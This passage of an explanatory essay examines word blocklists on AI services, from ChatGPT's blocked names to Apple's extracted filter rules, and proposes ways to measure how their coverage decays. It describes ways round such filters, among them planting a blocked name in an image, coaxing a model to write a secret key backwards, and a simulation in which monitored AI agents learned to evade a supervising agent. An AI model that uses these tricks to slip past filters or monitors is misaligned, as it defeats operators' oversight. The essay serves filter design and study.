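OpenAI edited the list to unblock "David Mayer", a name many people were joking about, within days of the first news reports, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names still triggered the error. The quick fix for one name did not mean that OpenAI regularly maintained the rest of the list. If the list was meant to prevent lawsuits, it also had gaps from the start. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, yet Ars Technica could mention him to ChatGPT without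 triggering the error.

How well the filter worked depends on which messages count as targeted. If OpenAI wanted to keep the exact string "Brian Hood" out of ChatGPT's outputs, the filter apparently caught every instance for at least a year and a half, including a period when people were trying to beat it. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports that users tried in various ways to make ChatGPT say "David Mayer" and kept getting errors. Misspellings didn't help them, because they wanted ChatGPT to produce the exact name.

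If the names were blocked to prevent false accusations, it is unknown how many the blocks stop. A sentence about "Mayor Hood" could repeat the bribery claim without containing his full name. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, argue that filters for exact names will block both too little and too much, and that more sophisticated filters will also be imperfect. Blocking a name can also produce new errors. Rall reports that when ChatGPT was asked who had won a certain prize or written one of his books, it either refused to answer or gave a false name.

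The false positives affected everyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. One real David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already suffered from a similar mistake because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the name as an alias. Mayer's family said he had trouble travelling, making payments and receiving letters until he died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected with the block.

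A visible block also gives people a reason to use the forbidden word against somebody else. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation. When ChatGPT read the picture, the chat stopped, and a user might not have known why. A website owner could have added a blocked name to a page to prevent ChatGPT from summarising it. Both tricks depend on the filter matching exactly as its designers intended, and neither reduces the list's coverage.

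### When the model's own vocabulary changes

The words that reach an output filter depend on which model is running. Suppose a bank blocks the phrase "guaranteed return" to stop its chatbot from promising profits. Of 1,000 such promises a month, the old model uses that phrase in 800. The bank then switches to a new model, which often writes "no-risk profit" instead and uses the blocked phrase in only 400. The filter's coverage drops from 80% to 40% in one day for all customers, although none has tried to evade it. An analyst who looked only at the coverage before and after might mistake this drop for the spread of a substitute word.

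False positives can change just as suddenly. A newer model might use a listed word more often in an innocent sense, or the operator might start offering the assistant to hospitals, whose staff often ask about drugs and anatomy. Wrongly blocked answers can then multiply even if the number of offensive answers stays the same.

Apple's software shows how hard it is for outsiders to find the cause of such a change. Apple runs a small language model on its phones and computers, and lets other developers use it in their apps. In 2025 a programmer published the model's filter rules, which Apple had encrypted and stored on the devices (BlueFalconHD, in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*). The files include exact phrases and regular expressions, with separate rules for rejecting a text, removing a phrase or replacing it. China's standard also calls for keyword checks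 on models that run on a user's device, and such lists are as exposed to extraction as TOM-Skype's were.

Developers have complained about the filters since the model's first test versions. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a 2025 thread on Apple's forum, the developer of a camping app reported errors on more than half of all prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent. In August 2026 another developer reported that the filter had blocked a harmless sporting name (*False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*). These reports come only from people who had a problem, so they can't show how common false positives are. The errors also don't show whether a word rule or a classifier caused them.

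In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer wrote in July 2026 that requests which had worked a couple of weeks earlier were now failing. The failures began around the release of version 26.5 of Apple's operating systems. Apple may have added rules, retrained a classifier or changed the model so that its answers triggered an old rule. An app's developer would see the same error in each case. If the filter did become stricter, at least this part of it wasn't static, and the developer noticed more false positives rather than lost coverage.

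### Lists and classifiers on current platforms

In late 2026, companies can still buy word lists for their AI products, but usually as one of several checks. Microsoft and AWS let customers write their own lists and run them alongside classifiers. The safety company Dynamo AI offers keyword rules along with checks for toxic language, personal data and invented facts. A match can block the text, warn the user or remove only the offending part.

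Google's adjustable safety filters for its Gemini models use classifiers that give each text two scores, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. The customer sets the threshold for blocking. At the medium setting, the filter blocks a response if either score is medium or high, and at the least strict blocking level, only if either score is high. Some customers can also turn off the blocking and apply their own rules to the scores.

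These filters are off by default for gemini-2.5-flash and every later model. Companies that keep the default rely on the model's training, and on any protections that customers can't adjust, to prevent harmful answers. The default makes sense if newer models rarely produce harmful text unprompted, because a filter would then mostly block innocent text, as Copilot's did.

A classifier may recognise that "gender" is a column heading in one text and part of an insult in another. But it can't guarantee that a given string will never appear, because its decision depends on a score. An operator who has promised a court to keep a name out of all answers may want that guarantee.

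### Jobs that still suit a list

A list works best when the operator wants to block the string itself, knows it in advance and expects few innocent uses. Secret keys are a good example. A key is a long string of characters that gives a program access to an account, and it works only if every character is correct. A model that leaks a key by accident will probably copy it exactly, so a list or pattern can catch it. But a person who wants to steal the key can ask the model to write it backwards or with spaces between the characters, which an exact match would miss.

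Patterns can catch secrets nobody has listed individually, but they need extra checks to avoid false positives. A 16-digit number could be a payment card number or a parcel's tracking number. Zuplo, which sells software that checks traffic between applications and AI models, offers three settings. Under "standard", a distinctive format is enough for a match, but an ambiguous one also needs a relevant word nearby. Under "corroborated", a nearby word is required for every type of data that has a list of relevant words. Under "aggressive", every match counts, and the company recommends only logging the results because so many will be mistakes.

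Operators also use matching to compare whole passages with a collection of known texts. GitHub checks whether Copilot's suggestions match publicly available code, and customers can either block a match or see where the code came from and what its licence requires. GitHub has also made the service available through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Exact matching suits this purpose better than it suits blocking offensive language, because the operator wants to detect copying. Unlike a short list of insults, the collection has to grow as programmers publish more code.

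Names are a harder case, even when the law requires a company to act. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask the company to keep inaccurate, excessive or outdated information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI asks for proof of identity and links to the relevant chats, then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It may refuse if, for example, the information concerns the person's public role. The policy does not commit OpenAI to any particular method of removal.

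This review could prevent another case like David Mayer's, because a person would check the request before anybody blocked the name. But it doesn't solve the problem of scale. Binns and Edwards note that Google received about 3 million requests in the first five years of Europe's right to be forgotten. A blocklist with even a tenth as many names would stop answers about many other people, since names like Brian Hood are not unique.

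The alternatives to name filters also have drawbacks. A company can instruct the model not to discuss certain people, but a model doesn't always follow instructions. Retraining it without their data is expensive, and "unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular documents without full retraining, tends to make the model worse at other things. This damage grows with the number of documents, so Binns and Edwards expect unlearning to suit people who appear online often enough for a model to know them, but not so often that forgetting them damages the model broadly. They would keep name filters to catch what the other methods miss.

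## What the cases share, and what changes when the reader is a model

The table compares the main cases. It omits the German and Italian tests of abuse detectors because the people who wrote the comments and tweets had little reason to evade the detectors.

| Case | Who wanted the blocked content | Were substitutes public? | Did the operator update the list? | What anyone measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
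| Napster | People sharing songs and people looking for them | Yes, on message boards and through encoder programs | Daily | Size of the list and the index |
| Instagram tags | Posters and their followers | Yes, in tag searches | Not known | Share of posts with altered tags |
| TikTok and Douyin | Creators and their viewers | Yes, in the videos | Not known | Share of words altered in film captions |
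| Spam | Senders, and the few recipients who bought something | Yes, in the messages | Yes, with each release | Share of archived spam that old releases caught |
| Chinese chat apps | People on both sides of a chat | Partly | From every few days to never | Changes to the lists |
| Image and video generators | The person typing the prompt | Sometimes, on forums | Yes, after bad publicity | Small tests by reporters |
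| Names blocked in ChatGPT | Hardly anyone | No | Rarely | How long a name stayed blocked |

Most of these lists missed many uses from the start, because many of the variants they left out were already common before the filter existed. The film captions on Douyin are an exception, because a list of the ordinary words would have matched nearly all uses at first.

In these cases, people also taught each other ways around the filter in public, from Napster's message boards to the Reddit forum about Sora, so operators could read the same posts. Where users followed a regular rule, such as adding digits, the operator could undo thousands of substitutes with one normalisation step.

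The speed of decay varies much more. The half-life would have been roughly four years for a list of the original Instagram tags and about five for the 2002 spam filter, while the Douyin captions showed no trend. ChatGPT's filter kept catching "Brian Hood" for at least a year and a half because users had no substitute for the exact name, although Irwin and Friedman suggested that every spam rule eventually loses its target.

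Much of this variation depends on whether anyone wants the blocked content and loses something by using the ordinary word. Instagram users altered tags that no longer worked in searches but mostly left alone those that only triggered a warning.

Researchers measured both half-lives by applying an old list to later messages, not by observing a list that its operator had left unchanged. The people who wrote those messages were dealing with the filters of their own time, so spammers in 2010 had to get past the filters of 2010. If everyone had still been running the 2002 release, spammers would have had less reason to keep changing their methods, but they could also have all settled on one trick that worked. The half-life could therefore have been longer or shorter than five years.

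The rapid turnover of words on TikTok may also be a poor guide to how fast a fixed list would decay. Daniel Klug, one of the researchers who interviewed creators there, said in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that "the platform learns" and that people then move to new codes, images or gestures.

### Clear to readers but missed by the filter

A substitute has to get past the filter and still make sense to its audience, and these requirements often conflict. In the captions Zhao studied, s人 could stand for 杀人 (shārén, "to kill someone") or 死人 (sǐrén, "dead person"). Viewers could hear the right word in the narration, but anyone watching with the sound off had to work it out from context.

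In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Jan Fillies, Ronald Robertson and Jeffrey Hancock describe this conflict mathematically. They model the share of an audience that understands an altered message as

U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − β)))

Here d is how heavily the sender has altered the message, for example the number of words replaced, and exp is the exponential function. β is the amount of alteration at which half the audience still understands the message, and α, which is positive, sets how steeply understanding drops around that point. β is higher for an audience that shares more background with the sender, such as a group of friends or a long-standing forum.

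Let D(d) be the probability that the filter flags the message. The sender then chooses the d that maximises

U(d) · (1 − D(d))

If the filter removes everything it flags, this product is the share of the audience that both receives the message and understands it.

If D has the same shape and the same α as U, and the filter misses half of the messages at an alteration of b, the sender's best choice is halfway between b and β. With α = 2, b = 1 and β = 3, the best d is 2, where 88% of the audience understands the message and the filter misses it 88% of the time. The product, U(1 − D), is 78%. If b and β are equal, U and D are equal too, so the product becomes U(1 − U), which can't exceed 25%. The sender does well only if the audience can still understand messages altered enough to get past the filter.

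An exact word list gives the sender a big advantage. D is 1 while the message contains a listed term and 0 once the sender has altered every one, so the sender can make the smallest change that breaks the match, which hardly affects understanding. This fits Stewart and colleagues' Instagram data, where tags one character away from the original were by far the most common variants. Normalisation forces senders to alter their words more heavily, so fewer readers understand them.

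The model can also represent decay. Fillies and colleagues expect people who interact repeatedly to tolerate heavier alteration, which raises β. If a list stays the same while more readers learn a substitute, senders who had used the ordinary word for fear of confusing people can switch to the substitute, and the list loses coverage.

### A test with seven models

Fillies and colleagues tested both halves of the model, replacing the human readers and the human-built filter with AI systems. They wrote 20 English sentences of 10 to 15 words containing common misinformation about COVID-19. GPT-4o picked the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its decision to call it misinformation. A researcher then replaced these words, starting with the most influential, to make five versions of each sentence, with between about 10% and 50% of the sentence changed. The researcher did this with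 seven techniques, including respellings, emojis, paraphrases and code words, which produced 700 altered sentences.

Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, then did two tasks. In the detection task, they judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. In the understanding task, they tried to recover the original words, and an answer counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

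Respelling words usually failed to hide a sentence from the models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, still flagged over 80% of the sentences after the researcher respelled five words in each. By the paper's estimates, five respelled words would hide fewer than half of the sentences from six of the seven models. The models handled swaps such as "3" for "e" easily, probably because people use them widely.

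Code words worked much better against detection. Depending on the model, between 1.7 and 3.7 of them were enough to hide half of the sentences. But the models' understanding fell to half at between 0.5 and 1.2 code words, and for all seven models this happened before half of the sentences escaped detection.

The paper gives two detection thresholds for GPT-4o mini, 2.7 code words in one table and 3.7 in another, without explaining the difference. Both are well above that model's threshold for understanding, 0.85.

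With the lower of these thresholds, the fitted curves for GPT-4o mini give a maximum U · (1 − D) of only about 3% for readers who have never seen the code words. If every reader already knew them, U would stay close to 1 and the sender could use four in a sentence, the number at which 80% of the sentences escaped. A code word is therefore of little use to a sender until the audience has learned it.

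The detectors in this test read whole sentences, so they could flag some sentences whose code words they could not decode. The remaining words must have revealed enough of the meaning. A word list checks only for the terms on it, so it would miss a sentence as soon as the sender had replaced every listed term.

The test was small and artificial. One researcher wrote the alterations, which may differ from those that communities invent, and no people took part as readers. The understanding scores are also uneven. For respellings, the curves fit poorly and gave two models a negative threshold, which is impossible for a count of altered words. The ranking of techniques is more reliable than any single figure, and Fillies and colleagues concluded that the choice of technique mattered more than the model.

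### When the only reader is a model

Fillies and colleagues assumed a sender who wants people, but not machines, to understand a message. In a private conversation with an AI model, the intended reader is itself a machine. Nobody has measured the decay of a word list on a private AI service, so what follows is inferred from their model and from research on how new words spread.

On a public platform, a new substitute is of little use until other people know it, and most new words don't spread easily. *The Road to Success* (2018) tracked new slang on Reddit by calculating the monthly share of each community's members who used a term. Some terms spread widely, some stayed within a small group, and some vanished. About 76% reached more than one community, but none reached all of them.

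Whether a word spreads also depends on who uses it. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) found that slang on Reddit was more likely to spread when its users connected otherwise separate groups. Using a term in many contexts may help it spread but can make it harder for newcomers to learn. *Making "fetch" happen* (2017) describes similar evidence from Usenet, where words used by more people and in more threads tended to become more common.

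This process takes time and happens in public, so researchers could use posts to date each word's first appearance and chart its growth. An operator can do the same to update a blocklist.

Two people talking privately can give a word or phrase an extra meaning through the history of their conversation, without waiting for other people to adopt it. Linguists call this an ad hoc convention. *From partners to populations* (2021) explains how such private meanings exist alongside those a whole population shares. Speakers begin with a general idea of what people mean by a word, adjust it for a particular partner, and carry only some of what they learn over to the next person.

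An AI model can be the partner. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) used a game that happens to resemble avoiding the words on a blocklist. A speaker had to get a listener to pick one of four everyday objects without using any part of its name. For "dustpan", the speaker could not write "pan" but could write "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". Each object came up six times in a 24-turn game.

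The researchers collected 200 games in which people described objects to GPT-4o without being told that the listener was a model. They excluded about a third of the speakers, who thought they were supposed to change their wording each time. Among the rest, descriptions became shorter and more consistent, and the model chose the right object more often. A person and a model can therefore settle on a substitute for a forbidden word within one conversation, even if nobody else has ever used it.

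The game supports the main step in the argument, which is that the model is the only reader that has to understand the user. But the players were not trying to evade a filter, and the objects were harmless. A model may also refuse a request that it understands.

This should make the initial gap larger on a private AI service. A TikTok creator who describes a subject in an unusual way risks losing viewers, but an AI user loses nothing if the model understands. Models can already understand many misspellings, descriptions and foreign words when an operator switches on the list. The user also sees at once whether a wording worked and can try another. In the formula, this means β is high from the start.

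After that, coverage should fall more slowly than on a platform, because users can't see the wordings others have found. If a user finds one that works and then stops using the service, it is lost unless they have posted it somewhere.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a list covers 60% of targeted messages at launch. Each month, 2% of the users who still type a listed term find a substitute and keep using it, while 5% of all users leave and are replaced by newcomers. On a platform where newcomers immediately copy the regulars, coverage falls by 2% a month, to 47% after one year and 18% after five. On a private service, newcomers start with the same habits as the first users. Coverage there falls to 50% after one year and levels off at around 43%, when users who know a substitute leave as fast as others discover one.

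New Instagram users could find altered tags through the app's search, but someone opening an AI chat for the first time has no similar place to find substitute words.

Decay should also vary more from user to user, since one may know a dozen substitutes while another still types the listed word. The closest precedent is the pair of Chinese chat programs that Crandall and colleagues tracked, because their users also wrote in private. But those users were writing to people, who had to know a substitute to understand it, so substitutes probably had to circulate somewhere before they were useful in a chat.

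An output filter may hold up better than a prompt filter, because the user has to get the model to both understand the substitute and write it. In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), models could sometimes follow a partner's changing language, but all of them struggled to introduce shorthand of their own. A model that understands a user's code word might therefore still answer with the ordinary word and trigger the filter.

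Developers can change this habit with training. After Hua and colleagues trained models on examples from television scripts, the models shortened their messages by up to 26% over a game. The effect depends on what the training rewards. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) found that rewarding a model only for being understood made its messages 7% longer over a game. These experiments measured brevity and consistency, not whether a model adopts a user's substitute for a blocked word, so they are only indirect evidence about output filters.

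### Forums, agents and newer models

The argument depends on discoveries staying private, but users of image generators already share theirs on forums, where one popular post could suddenly reduce coverage.

The size of the drop depends on how many targeted messages come from people who read the forum. Suppose 5% of the senders read it, and all of those readers adopt a new trick. A list's coverage falls only from 60% to 57% if they write as often as other senders, but it falls to 30% if they send half of all targeted messages. Heavy use by a small group is plausible for sexual images, where some people hold competitions to beat the filters. Zhao found a similar concentration on a public platform, where only about 9% of videos had more than a tenth of their sensitive words altered.

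Automated agents are a more serious problem for the argument. A program can try thousands of wordings, save the ones that work and share them with every other copy of itself, whereas a person may try three or four and forget them. Cai (2024), in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*, simulated conversations between AI agents monitored by a supervising agent. Over time, the monitored agents got better at both evading the supervisor and conveying information accurately. A model penalized in training for using listed words can also adopt its own substitutes.

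If agents send a large share of the targeted messages, coverage on a private service could collapse within days. An operator might notice thousands of similar requests from one account more easily than one person's rewording, but agents that spread their attempts across many accounts would be harder to spot.

People publish some AI output. A creator might ask a model to write a TikTok caption and tell it to use "unalive". The creator isn't trying to evade the AI service's own filter, but a list that contains "kill" and not "unalive" will miss the caption. Human readers need to know the word already, so the service's list loses coverage as fast as the word spreads elsewhere. This effect should be strongest for services that people use mainly to write posts and scripts.

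Finally, newer models learn slang from newer training data. A new model may correctly interpret a substitute that last year's model misread, so more of the messages that get past an unchanged prompt filter will produce a useful answer. Coverage would stay the same on the day of the upgrade, because users would still be writing the same messages, but it would fall later as users noticed that the new model understood wordings the old one had misread.

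For many substitutes this will make little difference, because users don't have to wait for a new model. They can explain a word in the conversation, as the players in the dustpan game did with their descriptions. Models can also learn a pattern from very few examples. To decode the Douyin captions, Zhao gave GPT-4o some sample answers and then trained it further on 20 more examples, though the results still needed checking by hand.

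Operators can use the same ability to find new substitutes and add them to a list. A newer model may help operators more than it helps users, who could already explain what they meant.

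## How to measure decay on a private AI service

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the coverage of a deployed AI model's blocklist changes over time. The closest work is AI Watchman, a monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). Every two weeks, the system sends the same Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service and to models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and records which texts they flag or refuse. In August 2025 it recorded a substantial, unannounced rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel.

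To measure decay, somebody has to collect new conversations from each period. A fixed set of texts can't show it, because an unchanged list gives the same result on the same text however much users change their wording. A fixed set can still show that an operator has changed the filter.

### The steps of a study

1. Save a dated copy of the list, together with its matching rules. A change in normalisation can alter coverage as much as a change in the words.
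2. Draw a random sample of conversations from each month, without using the list to choose them. The sample must include conversations that the filter blocked.
3. Label each conversation according to whether it carries the targeted meaning. The labellers should not see the date or know whether the list matched.
4. Run the saved list over the conversations with the targeted meaning. The share it matches is that month's coverage.
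5. Plot the logarithm of coverage against time, check for sudden drops and fit a straight line to estimate λ.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because coverage will be 100% if the sample comes only from blocked prompts and zero if it comes only from prompts that got through.

Users who are refused may reword a request several times, so the study should also count first attempts separately from retries. Otherwise a few persistent users could account for much of any apparent decay.

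A saved copy of the list, like the tests of old spam filters on later mail, doesn't show how users would have behaved if the operator had stopped updating it. For a low-risk category such as profanity, an operator could test this by leaving the list unchanged for a year, blocking matching messages for a random half of users and only recording matches for the rest. If coverage fell from 80% to 60% in the first group and from 80% to 75% in the second, blocking would explain about three-quarters of the first group's loss. The true effect of blocking could be larger, since people in both groups might read the same forum posts about getting past the filter.

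### How many conversations?

To compare coverage in two periods, C₁ and C₂, the number of targeted conversations needed from each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [C₁(1 − C₁) + C₂(1 − C₂)] / (C₁ − C₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80% to 75%,

n = 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

If one conversation in 1,000 carries the targeted meaning, a random sample needs about 1.1 million conversations per period. Some violations are much rarer. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 on a large social network, where the labelled sample contained no violations on many days.

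Waiting longer between samples makes much slower decay detectable. Two samples of 1,090 taken a month apart can reliably detect decay only if the half-life is about 11 months or less. Taken a year apart, they can detect decay with a half-life of up to about 11 years. If coverage really falls from 80% to 60% in a year, about 80 targeted conversations per period are enough to detect it, and finding that many takes a random sample of about 80,000 conversations.

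Weighted sampling can reduce the work further. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Software gives each item a risk score, and items with high scores are more likely to enter the sample. To remove the resulting bias towards risky items, the analysis divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so an item with a 1% chance counts as 100 items. At the same labelling cost, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views.

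The gain would probably be smaller for a study of decay, because a classifier is likely to give a low score to a message with an unfamiliar substitute word. Suppose a service has a million conversations a month, and 1,000 of them are targeted. A classifier gives high scores to 50,000 conversations, including 800 of the targeted ones. The operator labels 10,000 of the high-scoring conversations and 9,500 of the rest.

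| Group | Conversations | Targeted | Labelled | Targeted ones found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 50,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 160 | 5 |
| Low score | 950,000 | 200 | 9,500 | 2 | 100 |

A purely random sample of the same size would contain about 20 targeted conversations. This one contains 162, but two of them determine a fifth of the result. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each conversation's weight, gives about 42, so the gain is about twofold rather than eightfold.

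Moderate weights work better than extreme ones. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, as much as collecting about 3.4 times as many labels would. With extreme use, the margin was almost three times as wide as with moderate use.

### Labellers that miss the same words

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so a classifier or language model has to do most of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. Automated labellers make mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate matters. Suppose a labeller correctly flags 1,000 violations in a million conversations but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which adds about 1,000 false positives. If the list matches 800 of the real violations and 100 of the false positives,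 its measured coverage will be 45% instead of 80%. People can correct this by checking the 2,000 flagged conversations.

It is harder to correct for violations that the labeller misses. A classifier may have learned from examples chosen with an earlier word list, or it may rely heavily on familiar words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial hate-speech classifiers relied too much on the names of groups and did poorly when a message was implicit or paraphrased the name. If the labeller and the list miss the same messages, those messages are left out of the calculation and coverage looks too high.

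*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of this error. The researchers took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 unrelated ones containing the same ambiguous words, such as "smack" and "blues", and replaced those words with the names of Pokémon characters to imitate new slang. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration caught 95% of the opioid tweets before the replacement and 10% after it. Four language models, including GPT-5, caught an average of 59% after it.

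Some of the decay will be hidden if the labeller misses new words that are also missing from the list. For example, if a list's true coverage falls from 80% to 60% in a year, and the labeller recognises every message with a listed term but only 59% of the others, measured coverage would fall from 87% to 72%. The half-life would then appear to be about 43 months instead of 29.

Human labellers have blind spots too. One of the researchers marked a tweet containing "actavis" as unrelated to opioids, while all four models flagged it. Actavis is a company that once made a codeine cough syrup. The best reference would therefore combine several different models with people who know the community's slang. Those people would also read some conversations that no model flagged.

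Researchers should run the data from all periods through the same version of the labeller, in random order. If a newer model labels the later months, it may recognise substitutes that the old one missed, and coverage will seem to fall even if users' language hasn't changed. Researchers should also relabel the earlier months when someone discovers a new substitute.

### How often to update a list

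Once an operator knows λ, it can calculate what an update is worth. If each update restores coverage to C₀, and the operator updates the list at intervals of T, average coverage between updates is

C₀ · (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)

The table shows the average loss as a share of C₀.

| Interval | Half-life 29 months | Half-life 6 months | Half-life 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.3% | 1.3% | 7.6% |
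| Month | 1.2% | 5.6% | 28% |
| Three months | 3.5% | 15% | 58% |
| Year | 13% | 46% | 88% |

If the half-life is 29 months, updating the list weekly instead of monthly gains less than 1% of coverage. The weekly cycle that China's standard recommends would be worth the effort only for words that change much faster. For short update intervals, the average loss of coverage is about 0.35 times the interval divided by the half-life. With weekly updates, the loss reaches 5% only when the half-life falls to about seven weeks.

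The formula overstates the benefit of updates, because an operator can add only the substitutes it has found. It also assumes steady decay. If one popular post causes a sudden drop, the new trick works for half a week on average with weekly updates, and for about 15 days with monthly ones. An operator who watches the relevant forums and can edit the list the same day may do better than one who updates every Monday without checking them.

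Different parts of a list can also have different review schedules. The names of people in the news may need daily review, while a yearly review could be enough for insults.

### Other reasons coverage can change

Coverage can fall without anybody learning a substitute, for example because the mix of users changes. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Individuals changed their habits very little, and the changes across the whole service were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. An analyst should therefore calculate coverage separately for people who joined at different times. The result also suggests that most users won't discover many new wordings on their own, although the study did not look at evasion.

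The mix of topics changes too. Suppose a list covers 90% of targeted messages about drugs and 50% of those about self-harm. If drugs fall from three-quarters of these messages to half over a year, overall coverage drops from 80% to 70%, even though coverage of each topic stays the same. Holding the mix constant in the calculation removes this effect. Overall averages can also hide a problem. In a test on online comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that the general measure of change stayed below its alarm level while attacks on identity groups became more common and the classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments.

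Coverage can fall because some people give up after a refusal. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people type a listed word and the other 200 already use substitutes. If half of the 800 stop trying, coverage falls from 80% to 67% (400 of 600), even though no more messages get through than before. An operator should therefore report the number of missed messages as well as the percentage.

The operator can measure how a model update affects an output filter by running the same prompts through the old and new models on the same day and comparing how often the saved list matches the targeted answers.

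Substitutes for words that were never on the list don't change coverage, so an analyst should not count them as evasion.

Finally, a broken filter can look like decay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that a wrong setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for its contractors for 11 months and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers flagged. A study that relied on the filter's own record of blocks would then show coverage collapsing. Running the saved list over stored conversations avoids this problem.

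### Who has the conversations?

AI companies are best placed to run the study because they have the lists and often the logs. They can also handle the volume. According to Constantin, after Anthropic discovered the fault, it used one of its models to check every message the contractors had sent in 133 million exchanges. That is about 120 times the 1.1 million conversations needed here.

Companies could publish the results without releasing any conversations. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* already publishes similar figures for images of child sexual abuse. For January to June 2026, it lists 12,614 reports based on matches with known images and 2,018 based on a classifier that looks for new ones, so the list of known images accounts for 86% of the two combined. The list's true coverage is unknown because nobody knows how many images both methods missed. An operator could still publish the same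 split for a word list and its classifier every six months.

Outside researchers have several collections of conversations, but none is ideal. WildChat, an early one, contains chats from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. It now runs to July 2025. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), the public version contains about 3.2 million of the original 4.8 million conversations, because a filter removed the toxic ones. Those conversations matter most for a study of blocklists. The remaining violations are mainly ones the filter missed, so a word list would probably seem to catch a smaller share of violations than it really does.

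WildChat's users are also unusual. They knew that others would read their chats, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that experts were overrepresented among them. Hicke and Tomlinson also found large bursts of automated prompts later in the data, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them.

Donated chat histories are closer to ordinary private use. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law. The histories cover December 2022 to January 2026, which is long enough to detect slow decay. But at one violation per 1,000 conversations, they would contain only about 138 violations, and a few people might have written most of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a larger collection of 202,590 conversations from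 1,252 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

People who have tried to get around a filter may be reluctant to donate their chat history. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that in one project, only 767 of 2,884 eligible participants completed the study and handed over their chats.

Public exchanges could serve as a comparison. *@GrokSet* (2026) contains 182,707 public threads with Grok on X from March to October 2025, and users could see each other's wording in them. If blocklists decay faster when substitutes are visible, coverage should fall faster in threads like these than in private chats about the same subjects. Seven months may be too short to detect the difference.

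Outsiders usually lack the operator's list as well. They could use an open list of obscenities, as *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) did to count offensive terms in the training data of Apertus, an open language model. Since no chatbot user was trying to evade that list, the result would mostly measure the background rate of language change, which a study of evasion needs for comparison.

Auditors can measure decay without logs by sending two sets of prompts each month. One set stays the same, to check that the filter hasn't changed, and the other is updated to reflect how people currently write. If the filter keeps blocking the old prompts but misses more of the new ones, it has probably decayed. The auditors still have to find out how people write in private, and forum posts show only the tricks people chose to share.

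They should also test the service that people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that results from a developer interface may not apply to the chatbot, and that a company's terms may forbid automated testing of the chatbot. The researchers limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, 1,090 prompts would take about a day.

### Privacy and secret lists

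The conversations in such a study are often about self-harm, sex or drugs, and removing names doesn't make them anonymous. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated chat histories, notes that a combination of life events can identify a person. Its researchers remove names on the donor's device and will not publish the text, though other academics can apply to see part of it.

An AI company can reduce the privacy risk by labelling conversations on its own systems and publishing only monthly totals. People would still have to read a sample of conversations to check the labels, but a few thousand should be enough. Deleting the text early protects users, but then nobody can relabel old conversations when a new substitute word is discovered. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the sampled conversations, for a fixed period and with limited access.

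Publishing the list would let outsiders measure its coverage and find its mistakes. Programmers might have learned sooner why Copilot stopped at the word "gender". The main objection is that a published list also shows users which words to avoid. But users of a private AI service can already test one wording after another and see which ones fail. A list stored on the user's device is also hard to keep secret, as TOM-Skype and Apple discovered. Still, a complete list would save an automated agent thousands of attempts, some of which might have alerted the operator.

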